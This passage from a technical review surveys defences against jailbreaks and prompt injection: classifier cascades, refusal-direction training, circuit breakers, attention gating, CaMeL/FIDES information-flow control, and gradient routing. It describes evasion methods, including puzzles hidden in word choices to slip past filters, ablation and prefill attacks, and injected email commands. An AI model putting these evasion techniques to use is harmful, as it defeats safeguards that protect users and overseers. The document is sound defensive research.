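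The later systems also use a cascade, in which a cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. In the final version, the cheap monitor is a linear probe on Claude's activations. Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real requests refused |
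|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 28% | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Giving the classifier the prompt halved the rate of vulnerabilities and reduced refusals. The counts are small, and the systems guarded different Claude models, so the exact rates are uncertain. The benefit of understanding the reply seems to have outweighed any harm from exposing the classifier to the prompt, but the rates combine all kinds of attack and don't show how much harm the exposure did.

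Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but not that it is impossible to defeat. Participants in the reward programme also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so context that misleads either the probe or the classifier is less likely to mislead the other. But the second stage doesn't run on exchanges that the probe scores below the threshold, so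 context that lowers the probe's score far enough gets past both stages.

### Why a weaker filter cannot catch everything

Red-teaming can't show that a filter will stop every attack. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can recognise every harmful prompt. They assume the filter is weaker because a filter as capable as the model could replace the model, and someone would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

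The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The best-known version hides a message behind the number

$$s = a^{2^t} \bmod N$$

where N is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can calculate s by a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to start with a and square it t times, one step after another, so even many computers working together would not be much faster.

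The attacker then has to hide the puzzle in a prompt that looks harmless. Suppose a program writes harmless prompts and sometimes flips a coin to choose between two equally good words. Twenty such choices record twenty coin flips. An attacker can replace the coin flips with the binary digits of a puzzle that contains a harmful instruction. The digits look random, so the prompt looks like any other from the program. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the word choices, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

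Ball and colleagues prove related results under other assumptions:

| What the filter checks | Cryptographic assumption | Which filters fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those that run much faster than the model |
| Prompts, when the attacker and the model share a secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | All that run in polynomial time |
| Prompts, when the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |
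| Replies together with their prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient ones, including some slower than the model |

Polynomial time is the usual theoretical standard for a practical computation, so the second and third results also cover filters more powerful than the model. But both results require a model that cooperates with the attacker.

These theorems show that certain models exist, but not that any current model is one of them. Ball and colleagues admit that their models behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, citing the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't indicate how often a filter for an ordinary model would fail. The result for replies also depends on harm being hard to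 recognise in the text, so it doesn't apply if the model solves the puzzle and then writes plain instructions for a weapon, which a classifier can read.

Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement, because a filter outside the model can't make it safe. The failure their theorem describes is different from persuasion, so a fully encapsulated filter, which persuasion couldn't affect, could still miss harm that only a more powerful computation could find.

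Unlike an outside filter, a probe reads activations from the model's own processing, so it might detect the harmful instruction after the model has solved the puzzle. But *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that probes have a cryptographic limit too. Suppose a model behaves badly only on inputs picked out by something close to a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient method can tell from random ones. A complex probe could memorise all its training examples and still do no better than guessing on new inputs, because doing better would break the function's pseudorandomness. The argument covers the worst case, and the paper accepts that complex probes may work where linear ones fail if the trigger is simpler.

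## Training refusal to survive suppression

A monitor can block a harmful reply, but it doesn't make the model more likely to refuse. Developers can also fine-tune the model, without changing its architecture, to refuse even when a jailbreak weakens the activations that normally produce refusal.

### How much refusal depends on one direction

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found that six kinds of jailbreak all weakened models' activations along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. In one fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, a jailbreak that scrambles the word order of a request weakened these activations by 96% and obtained harmful answers to 82% of requests. When the researchers restored the activations while the model wrote its reply, the attack never succeeded. When they added a random vector of the same size instead, it still succeeded 80% of the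 time.

Coalson and Hong call this kind of refusal "fail-open", because the model complies when one part of the mechanism fails. They want refusal to be "fail-closed", so that the model still refuses when a part fails.

The refusal mechanism may be so concentrated partly because the refusals used in training all begin the same way. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a 1-billion-parameter model and traced its refusal direction to what it learned from the first token of refusals. Repetitive openings concentrated the training updates in a few directions, and varying the openings spread the updates out and made refusal harder to ablate. This fits the evidence that refusal is partly a choice of opening words.

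Not every model has this weak point. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Ablating the refusal direction from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals on new requests. A direction averaged over the model's reasoning removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Coalson and Hong tested only models that don't reason first, and acknowledge that reasoning models may refuse differently.

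### Redirecting harmful activations

An earlier method, circuit breakers, acts on the activations behind harmful output instead of on refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, fine-tuned a model while keeping a frozen copy of the original for comparison. On harmful text, they minimised

$$L = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{original}},\, h_{\text{new}})\big)$$

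where the two h's are the activations of the original and the new model on the same text. If the original activation is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8), the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one, as (0, 1) is. A second loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to the original. When the trained model starts to write something harmful, its activations no longer support the continuation, and it often produces gibberish.

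Zou and colleagues argued that their method should work against any jailbreak, because the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". That would be a kind of encapsulation, since context could lead the model to begin a harmful reply but could not change how the model represented the reply. On Llama 3 8B, the method cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% across plain requests and nine kinds of attack.

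Later tests contradicted the argument. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks on the same trained model, and an AI judge scored 54.2% of them as successful. The judge was sometimes wrong, but the researchers confirmed five further attacks by hand. In those five conversations, the harmful reply scored as more benign on probes when the model had the earlier messages, so the representation depended on context.

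Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated a test in which the attacker edits the vectors that enter the first layer instead of writing text. The original evaluation reported 9.6% success on Llama 3 8B. They raised this to 100% with a better search, a different starting point and 20 replies per request. Someone who can only send messages can't carry out this attack, and the attack also defeated every other model they tried, so the result mainly shows that the first evaluation was too weak.

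The method also works better on some models than on others. When *HARC* retested it against four jailbreaks, the average harm score fell from 0.43 to 0.12 on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.51 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Removing the refusal direction during training

DeepRefusal, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. The researchers first find the direction by Arditi and colleagues' method. During fine-tuning, they make a random draw for each layer, and another for each token within it, and ablate the direction only where both draws come up 1:

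$$h' = h - Q\,M\,(h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Q is the draw for the layer and M is the draw for the token. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.5, training ablates the direction in about a quarter of cases. The model still has to refuse, so it must rebuild the signal elsewhere or refuse in another way.

Some training examples also put the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply before the refusal, so the model learns to stop after it has begun to comply.

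The choice of p matters a great deal. These are results for Llama 3 8B. The first measure is how often ablating the refusal direction produced a harmful answer, and the second is how often the model refused harmless requests of a kind that tends to cause mistaken refusals:

| Probability p | Attack success under ablation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
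| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Each part of the training protects mainly against the attack it simulates. A model trained with ablation but without harmful openings gave no harmful answers under ablation, but it gave them 83.7% of the time when the attacker supplied the first words of its reply. A model trained with harmful openings but without ablation gave harmful answers 3.0% of the time when the attacker supplied the first words and 77.7% of the time under ablation.

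The training also gave some protection against attacks it did not simulate. Against a jailbreak that disguised requests as code, it reduced Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers from 87.1% to 0.2%. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the rate fell only from 86.5% to 73.5%.

Xie and colleagues partly adapted their ablation attack to the defence by computing a new refusal direction from each trained model. The attack still produced harmful answers to 36.9% of requests in Llama 2. Coalson and Hong later tested DeepRefusal on Llama 3 8B. Ablating a direction found with Wollschläger and colleagues' optimisation method produced harmful answers to 37.5% of requests, compared with 16.0% for a difference-of-means direction. So a model trained to refuse when one direction is removed may still depend on another direction to refuse.

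### Removing every direction found so far

Coalson and Hong's own method repeats the process to prevent this. In each round, they search for a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing and add it to those from earlier rounds. They then ablate all of these directions at every layer and token while fine-tuning the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests. On harmless prompts, they ablate nothing and train the model to match the original's next-word probabilities. They ran ten rounds and kept the version that best resisted a separate set of attacks.

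Several directions need a more general formula for ablation:

$$h' = h - Q\,Q^{\top} h$$

Here the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the directions to be removed. Removing the original directions one after another would not work if they overlapped. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (4, 5). Removing the first direction gives (0, 5), which has a component of 4 along the second. Removing that component gives (0, 5) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−2.4, 1.8), which again has a component along the first direction.

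The formula instead uses (1, 0) and (0, 1), which span the same plane, and gives (0, 0). Nothing remains because these two directions span the whole two-dimensional space. If the activation had a third number, the formula would leave it unchanged. Each activation in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so removing ten directions leaves nearly all of the space intact.

Removing the earlier directions was essential. When Coalson and Hong ablated only the newest direction in each round, Llama 3 8B also learned several directions that could cause refusal, but ablating all ten directions together raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 97%. Joint ablation raised the rate to only 1% in the model trained with the full method.

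That result shows that refusal no longer depends on any of the ten directions, but not which mechanisms replaced them. Training had also rewarded something close to this independence, since each round taught the model to refuse without the directions found so far. When the researchers optimised a new direction against the finished Llama 3 8B and ablated it, the model gave harmful answers to 17% of requests. The three other models they tested this way did so for at most 1.5%.

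### Attacks on fail-closed models

Coalson and Hong tested six jailbreaks on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Their method reduced the average attack success rate from about 28% to 1.6%. The best alternative, which trains models to resist disturbances to their activations, reduced it to 2.1%, and the difference between the two methods was not quite statistically significant.

Three of the jailbreaks adapted their prompts to each defended model. One searched for a meaningless suffix, another evolved a fluent preamble, and the third had another language model rewrite the request after each failure. The other three, which used fixed templates, persuasion and scrambled word order, did not adapt. Persuasion succeeded on 2% to 8% of attempts against the original models and on at most 0.3% after training. None of the six was designed to suppress all the learned directions at once, so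 the results don't show how well the method would withstand an attacker who knew how it worked and targeted it.

The trained models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts, averaged over two sets, compared with about 95% for the original models. Compliance hardly changed on ordinary instructions, at about 97%, but fell from about 92% to 80% on harmless prompts that sound harmful.

Other attacks succeeded more often against some of the models. When the attacker supplied the opening words of the reply, the trained Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, while the two Gemma models and Qwen did so at most 5.5% of the time. Scrambling the word order succeeded against Gemma 2 9B on 21.5% of requests. When attackers tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request, they obtained harmful answers to 12% to 14% of requests in the two models tested.

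Coalson and Hong also measured how jailbreaks affected the ten directions in Llama 3 8B. The first five were active on harmful requests. Meaningless suffixes weakened all five by 10% to 15%, while the evolved preambles and rewritten requests weakened the first two by 53% to 58% and the next three by 25% to 45%. The last five directions were hardly active on any prompt, perhaps because the later rounds had taught the model to refuse in ways that a single direction can't capture. So context still changed the activations behind refusal, but enough of the signal usually remained for the model to refuse.

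### Tying refusal to recognition

*HARC* takes a different approach, based on its finding that jailbreaks can separate a model's recognition of harm from its refusal. It fine-tunes the model so that both signals are strong on harmful requests and weak on harmless ones. The loss for a harmful request is

$$L = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where p_harm is the cosine similarity between the activation at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction. p_ref is the similarity between the activation at a template token after the request and the refusal direction. The target m is 0.5. If p_harm is 0.4 and p_ref is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. For a harmless request, the loss penalises any similarity above zero.

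The same loss applies to the reply, using directions computed from replies and activations averaged over the first 32 tokens. This is meant to help when a model misses the harm in a request but recognises it while writing the answer. Other parts of the training teach the model to write explicit refusals and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. The researchers recompute the directions every 200 steps because training changes the activations they come from.

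Training links refusal to recognition indirectly, by raising both signals on the same requests. The loss itself does not make refusal depend on recognition, because raising p_ref from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the loss by 0.4 whatever the value of p_harm. After training, the two directions were more closely aligned in the layers the loss targeted, so a change along one would also produce some change along the other.

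*HARC* reports that this cut average attack success 4.67-fold on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75-fold on Qwen 2.5 7B. To measure attack success, the researchers had an AI judge score each reply from 1 to 5, then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1, so the result is not the share of attacks that worked. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the replies were fully harmful, or that every reply was slightly evasive but gave no dangerous detail.

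| Jailbreak | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| Disguise as code | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |

The refusal rate on harmless prompts that sounded harmful also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen. The method worked on larger models too. On Llama 3.1 70B, the average score fell from 0.618 to 0.064.

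Applying the loss to both the prompt and the reply did not make the models more robust than applying it to only one of them. Across three of the jailbreaks, Llama's average score was 0.120 with the loss on the prompt alone, 0.113 with the loss on the reply alone, and 0.120 with both. Applying it to both did produce the fewest mistaken refusals.

Requests disguised as code remained the hardest case, because the model barely represented them as harmful before the reply. *HARC* attributes this to the loss, which it says gives almost no training signal when an activation is at right angles to both directions. But cosine similarity changes fastest at right angles, so the loss would give a strong signal for such an activation if the training data included it. A more likely explanation is that the training data contained few or no such requests. *HARC* suggests including them when computing the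 directions.

The researchers tested the defence against existing jailbreak prompts but not against attacks designed to defeat it. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid the protection, while circuit breakers retained some protection until about 400.

### Redundancy and coupling compared with encapsulation

These methods make refusal harder to suppress, but context can still weaken it. Suppose a model refuses when its activation along the refusal direction is above 2. A harmful request produces a value of 3, and a roleplay lowers it by 1.5, so the model complies. If training raises the original value to 6, the same roleplay leaves it at 4.5 and the model refuses. A context that lowered the value by 5 would still make the model comply. If refusal were encapsulated, no context could lower the value.

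Fail-closed training adds redundancy, which helps most when the mechanisms fail independently. If five mechanisms each failed independently on 10% of jailbreaks, all five would fail on one jailbreak in 100,000. If the same jailbreaks defeated all of them, the combined failure rate would still be 10%. The suppression measurements fall between these extremes, because a single attack weakened all five active directions but by different amounts.

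Redundant mechanisms may also share a weak point. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found no direction, group of directions or layer whose removal made its small models comply selectively. But supplying the first words of the reply still defeated refusal, much as it did in the fail-closed Llama 3 8B. Spreading refusal over many directions doesn't help if they all have to act through the opening of the reply, or if they all depend on the same recognition of harm and that recognition fails.

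Coupling refusal to recognition makes the two less separate, since a change in one is more likely to affect the other. This is useful when the model recognises harm but complies anyway, as in many roleplay jailbreaks. But errors in recognition also carry over to refusal, whether the model misses harm in disguised code or wrongly detects it in a harmless request.

*HARC* strengthens the link from recognition to refusal but doesn't remove the other influences on refusal. A much stronger form of coupling could encapsulate the decision to refuse, so that no persona or format instruction could override it. Even then, context such as the earlier messages in a Crescendo attack could affect recognition.

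## Architectures that separate instructions, data and safety functions

Training can make a refusal harder to suppress, but attention can still carry information from anywhere in the prompt to the start of the reply. Other researchers change the architecture, or the software around the model, to limit where that information can go. Most of them want to stop prompt injection, so their designs separate a user's trusted instructions from untrusted data such as web pages. The weakest designs only label the data. Stricter ones reduce or block attention to it, and the strictest prevent a model that has read the data from choosing the agent's actions.

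### Marking every token with its source

Special tokens can mark where the data in a prompt begins and ends. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that only those few tokens carry this information, so the signal may fade in a long document. They instead add a learned vector to every token according to its role: system instruction, user instruction, data or model output. The software that assembles the prompt assigns the roles, so an attacker can't change them by typing a marker.

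Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vectors of data tokens instead. They divide each vector into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (-y, x)$$

Suppose the vector for "send" is (3, 1). In an instruction it stays at (3, 1), but in data it is rotated to (−1, 3), which has the same length and is at right angles to the original. Adding a segment embedding of (0, 2) would instead move it to (3, 3). The rotation is the same for every token and adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to use it.

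Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. To measure separation, they inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the extra instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. ASIDE raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points over standard models with the same fine-tuning, while segment embeddings gave no consistent improvement.

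The results on prompt injection were similar. These are average attack success rates across the six models on two benchmarks, BIPIA and StruQ:

| Injections hidden in the data | Standard model | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, at the end of the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, at the beginning and end | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

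The averages combine results that vary widely between models. In the last test, ASIDE cut the success rate from 45% to 8% in Qwen3 8B, but the rate rose from 45% to 50% in Llama 2 7B.

Wu and colleagues had reported better results for segment embeddings, with average gains in robustness of up to 16 points on StruQ, whether or not the training data included attacks. Both teams tested Llama 2 13B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement.

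Rotation may work better because it keeps instructions and data more distinguishable in later layers. At the first layer, a probe could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly with either method. In later layers, its accuracy fell to roughly the standard model's level with segment embeddings but stayed higher with ASIDE. When Zverev and colleagues gave injected instructions the unrotated vectors in an ASIDE model, the model followed them almost twice as often, so the rotation itself provides some of the protection.

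Marking text as data doesn't stop the model from attending to it, and the model still has to learn to treat it differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction that distinguishes instructions from other text was active on 39% of injected tokens in the standard model and 15% with ASIDE.

ASIDE also reduced performance outside the single exchanges used to train it. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email and bank payments. The model completed only 10% of the tasks because it struggled to produce usable tool calls. On a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, ASIDE hardly affected the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B when the prompt contained only the question, but accuracy fell from 68% to 52% when the prompt also contained five worked examples. The researchers suspect that extensive fine-tuning on narrow data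 caused these problems. If so, broader training might reduce them.

### Turning attention down

Shilov and colleagues' own method reduces the attention that the model gives to untrusted text. They put a learned gate on each attention head for each combination of sources, such as trusted text reading untrusted text. The gate multiplies the attention weight, and the head then rescales its weights to add up to one:

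$$\tilde{\alpha}_j = \frac{s_j\,\alpha_j}{\sum_k s_k\,\alpha_k}$$

Here α_j is the original weight on token j, and s_j is the gate for that token's source, between 0 and 1. In the earlier attention example, untrusted text with a fifth of the attention brought the sum down to −0.2, which favoured compliance. A gate of 0.1 on that text reduces its share to about 0.02, and the sum becomes 0.85. The untrusted value would now have to be below −40 to make the sum negative, compared with −4 before.

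The gates can differ between heads, so a web page can have little effect on a head that is used for following instructions while another head still retrieves facts from it. The method trains only 46,080 parameters for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and leaves the original weights unchanged, which may be why it reduces performance so little. GPT-OSS-20B scored 67% with the gates on the test where ASIDE had reduced its score from 68% to 52%.

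To test the gates, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to write injections. The best attacker trained this way succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B 97% of the time. It succeeded 85% of the time against a version fine-tuned with SecAlign, a method that teaches models to ignore injected instructions, and 10% of the time against the version with gates. For the Llama model, the highest rates were 99%, 82% and 1%.

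The protection may be weaker than these low rates suggest. An attacker learns from its successes, and the one trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B had few to learn from, because only 3% of its training attempts succeeded. The 10% came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. In another test, the attackers could read the model's weights and search directly for an effective string of tokens. They reached 50% success against both the unprotected and the gated model, but the gated model took about three times as much computation.

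A learned gate never closes completely, so some influence always remains. The gates also do nothing when all the text comes from one source, because the rescaling cancels them out. System and user messages normally both count as trusted, so the gates would add no protection against a user who wraps a harmful request in a roleplay.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes a related design that adds a signal for each token's origin and strongly reduces the attention the reply gives to untrusted tokens. The design leaves other attention connections largely open, so if user text follows a web page, information from the page could still reach the reply through the user text.

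### Closing attention completely

If the gate is exactly zero at every layer and for every later token, no information from the hidden text can reach the rest of the model. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) uses such a mask to hide chosen passages of a prompt. The mask guarantees a form of noninterference, in which changing a passage's content cannot change any activation outside it, as long as its position and length stay the same. This requires the mask to block every route out of the passage. According to the paper, an earlier design that masked text by trust level still gave the model access to untrusted text while it generated its reply.

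The drawback is that the model can't use the hidden text at all, even to summarise it. A less drastic design would hide the text from one part of the system and let another part pass on what is needed. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) tested this idea in a small arithmetic experiment unrelated to safety.

Marincat arranged four copies of a 500-million-parameter language model in a chain. The task was to start with a number and apply up to three operations described in words, using arithmetic modulo 17, so adding 14 to 5 gives 2. The first module could attend only to the starting number, and each of the others only to its own operation, along with the shared question. Information from the rest of the prompt could reach a module only in a packet of two 896-dimensional vectors from the module before it.

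For comparison, Marincat trained otherwise identical chains in which every module could read everything. In nine of ten pairs, the restricted chain scored at least 20 points higher on new combinations of operations. The median advantage was 76 points for two operations and 61 for three. Most unrestricted chains had memorised the combinations they saw in training and did little better than chance on new ones.

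The packets seemed to carry the running total. When Marincat replaced a packet with one from a different problem that had reached the same total, the six restricted chains examined gave the same answer 94% to 100% of the time. A packet with a different total tended to change the answer to the one that total would give. When Marincat removed all the packets, every restricted chain's performance fell to chance.

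This resembles Clarke's account of vision, in which outside influences act only at the joints between encapsulated modules. A harm-judging module could similarly read only the request, while another module read the surrounding story and sent it a packet. But the mask only guarantees that the story arrives by packet, not what the packet contains. Its 1,792 numbers could hold much more than a running total, so a packet trained to carry relevant facts might also carry the story's persuasive influence.

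Marincat's results also have limits. The mask identified each module's operation for it, which may explain some of the advantage. The restricted chains narrowly missed one of the targets set in advance, with a median accuracy on three operations of 69.88% instead of 70%. In an earlier batch, all ten chains failed a test of whether they had kept their ordinary language ability. No chain still worked when Marincat switched it to the other type of mask after training, so a developer probably couldn't add such a restriction to a finished model without retraining it.

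In *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models*, Fang (2026) restricts learning instead of attention. Fang's system, also a small demonstration, sorts what a simulated robot sees into 64 symbols, and a separate component supplies words for the objects. When training on the words could change the symbols, the system usually ended up using only about two of them. Fang therefore blocked the words' training signal from reaching the symbols and connected the two with a simple table that counted how often each word occurred with each symbol. All 64 symbols remained in use, and the full system named objects with 97% accuracy in the main test.

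The block prevents diachronic penetration, in which language changes how the system learns to see. Language also can't directly change a symbol while the system runs, because the part that produces symbols receives only observations as input. Words can still affect those observations by suggesting that the robot move somewhere else. A language model doesn't separate its inputs this way, so even if a developer blocked the training signal to its harm representation, the text of a story could still reach that representation at run time.

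### Taking decisions about actions out of the model's hands

Pant and colleagues' theorem that instructions and data are inseparable doesn't apply when software outside the model makes the decision. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes this approach for agents. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of using one language model to plan and another to read untrusted text.

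As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to use and how data should pass between them. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from an email or a web page, the second model extracts it, and the interpreter stores the result in a variable. This second model can't use tools or send instructions to the planner. If an email contains the command "forward everything to this address", the command can at most change the value of a variable.

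*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that bad data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, an attacker could change the account number on a bill that the user asks the agent to pay. CaMeL therefore labels each variable with where its value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these labels before every tool call. A developer could require account numbers to come from the user's saved contacts, which would block this payment. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects the remaining loss in performance to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

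*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planning model work step by step instead of writing the whole program first. Every piece of data has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

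The labels also apply to the planner's decisions. Once the planner has read an untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the software blocks consequential actions such as sending money. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted results into variables and showing the planner only their names. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for three emails to be summarised and the summary sent to a coworker. The planner fetches the emails, has an isolated model summarise the variable's contents, and sends the summary without reading it. An injection in an email could make the summary false or empty, but it couldn't change who receives it or make the planner use another tool.

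Some tasks require the planner to receive information from the data. If the user wants a calendar entry only when an email proposes a meeting, the planner's decision depends on whether the email does so. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to "yes" or "no" and pass only that answer to the planner. This is a precise form of wide-scope encapsulation, because the design limits how much outside information reaches the decision. One such answer lets an attacker choose between two courses of action, and ten answers could let an attacker choose among as many as 1,024.

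Costa and colleagues prove that their labelling method can enforce explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy prevents secret data from being copied to places where outsiders can read it, but allows the data to affect which steps the agent takes. Suppose an agent sends a routine email only if a confidential file mentions a merger. The email contains nothing from the file, but anyone who knows the rule learns about the merger when the email arrives. Noninterference would prevent this, but it would also forbid almost any outward action after the agent had read something secret.

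They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks, and FIDES without its policy checks carried out 21. With the checks on, neither carried out any. The table gives the share of tasks that each completed when nobody was attacking:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
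| Email and calendar | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The checks alone stopped the attacks, and hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost performance. Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%. More recent models would probably lose less performance.

But better models can't recover all of the loss. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. The user would need a way to mark that particular file as trustworthy.

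The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the agent's decisions are sensible. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The agent judged a payment suspicious from its size alone and changed the password without reading the description, which was the most useful evidence. This broke no rule, because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

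### Separating parts of the model during training

The designs above limit what information reaches a part of the system. Gradient routing limits which training examples can change which weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by masking the gradients, the signals that tell each weight how to change after a training example. For an activation a, their code computes

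$$x = m\,a + (1 - m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. If m is 1, the weights that produced a learn from the example as usual, and if m is 0, they don't learn from it through this activation. But if a is 4, x is 4 in both cases. The mask affects only learning, and the model's computation on that example is the same as it would be without it.

Cloud and colleagues trained a small 20-layer language model so that, in 13 of the layers, examples where the next word was "California" could affect only one number in the residual stream. That number also came to represent related words, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted the examples for those words. They call this absorption, and it means the method can work even when the labels miss some relevant examples.

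Later studies use routing to remove dangerous knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and assigned biology to one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each block. Articles labelled as biology could change only those parts. After training, the researchers set those parts to zero. The model then needed 350 steps of retraining on biology to recover what it had lost, compared with 50 for a model that had learned biology normally and then undergone a standard unlearning procedure. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

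Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a separate small MLP to each layer for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, and can switch each one on or off:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

E₁ is the main MLP, which is always on, the other E's are the added modules, and each m is 1 or 0. A company could then use the same model for everyone and switch on the virology module only for approved laboratories. The approach worked in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and training took no more compute than an ordinary run. When only half of the training data had labels, a model with a module switched off did about as well on the missing subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained with the labelled data filtered out did about as well as an ordinary model 85% of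 the way through. The researchers did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

If the company's software controls whether a module is on, no argument in the prompt can switch it on. But the prompt can still supply the knowledge the model lacks when the module is off. According to the Wikipedia study, its models are probably vulnerable to this, as models trained on filtered data are.

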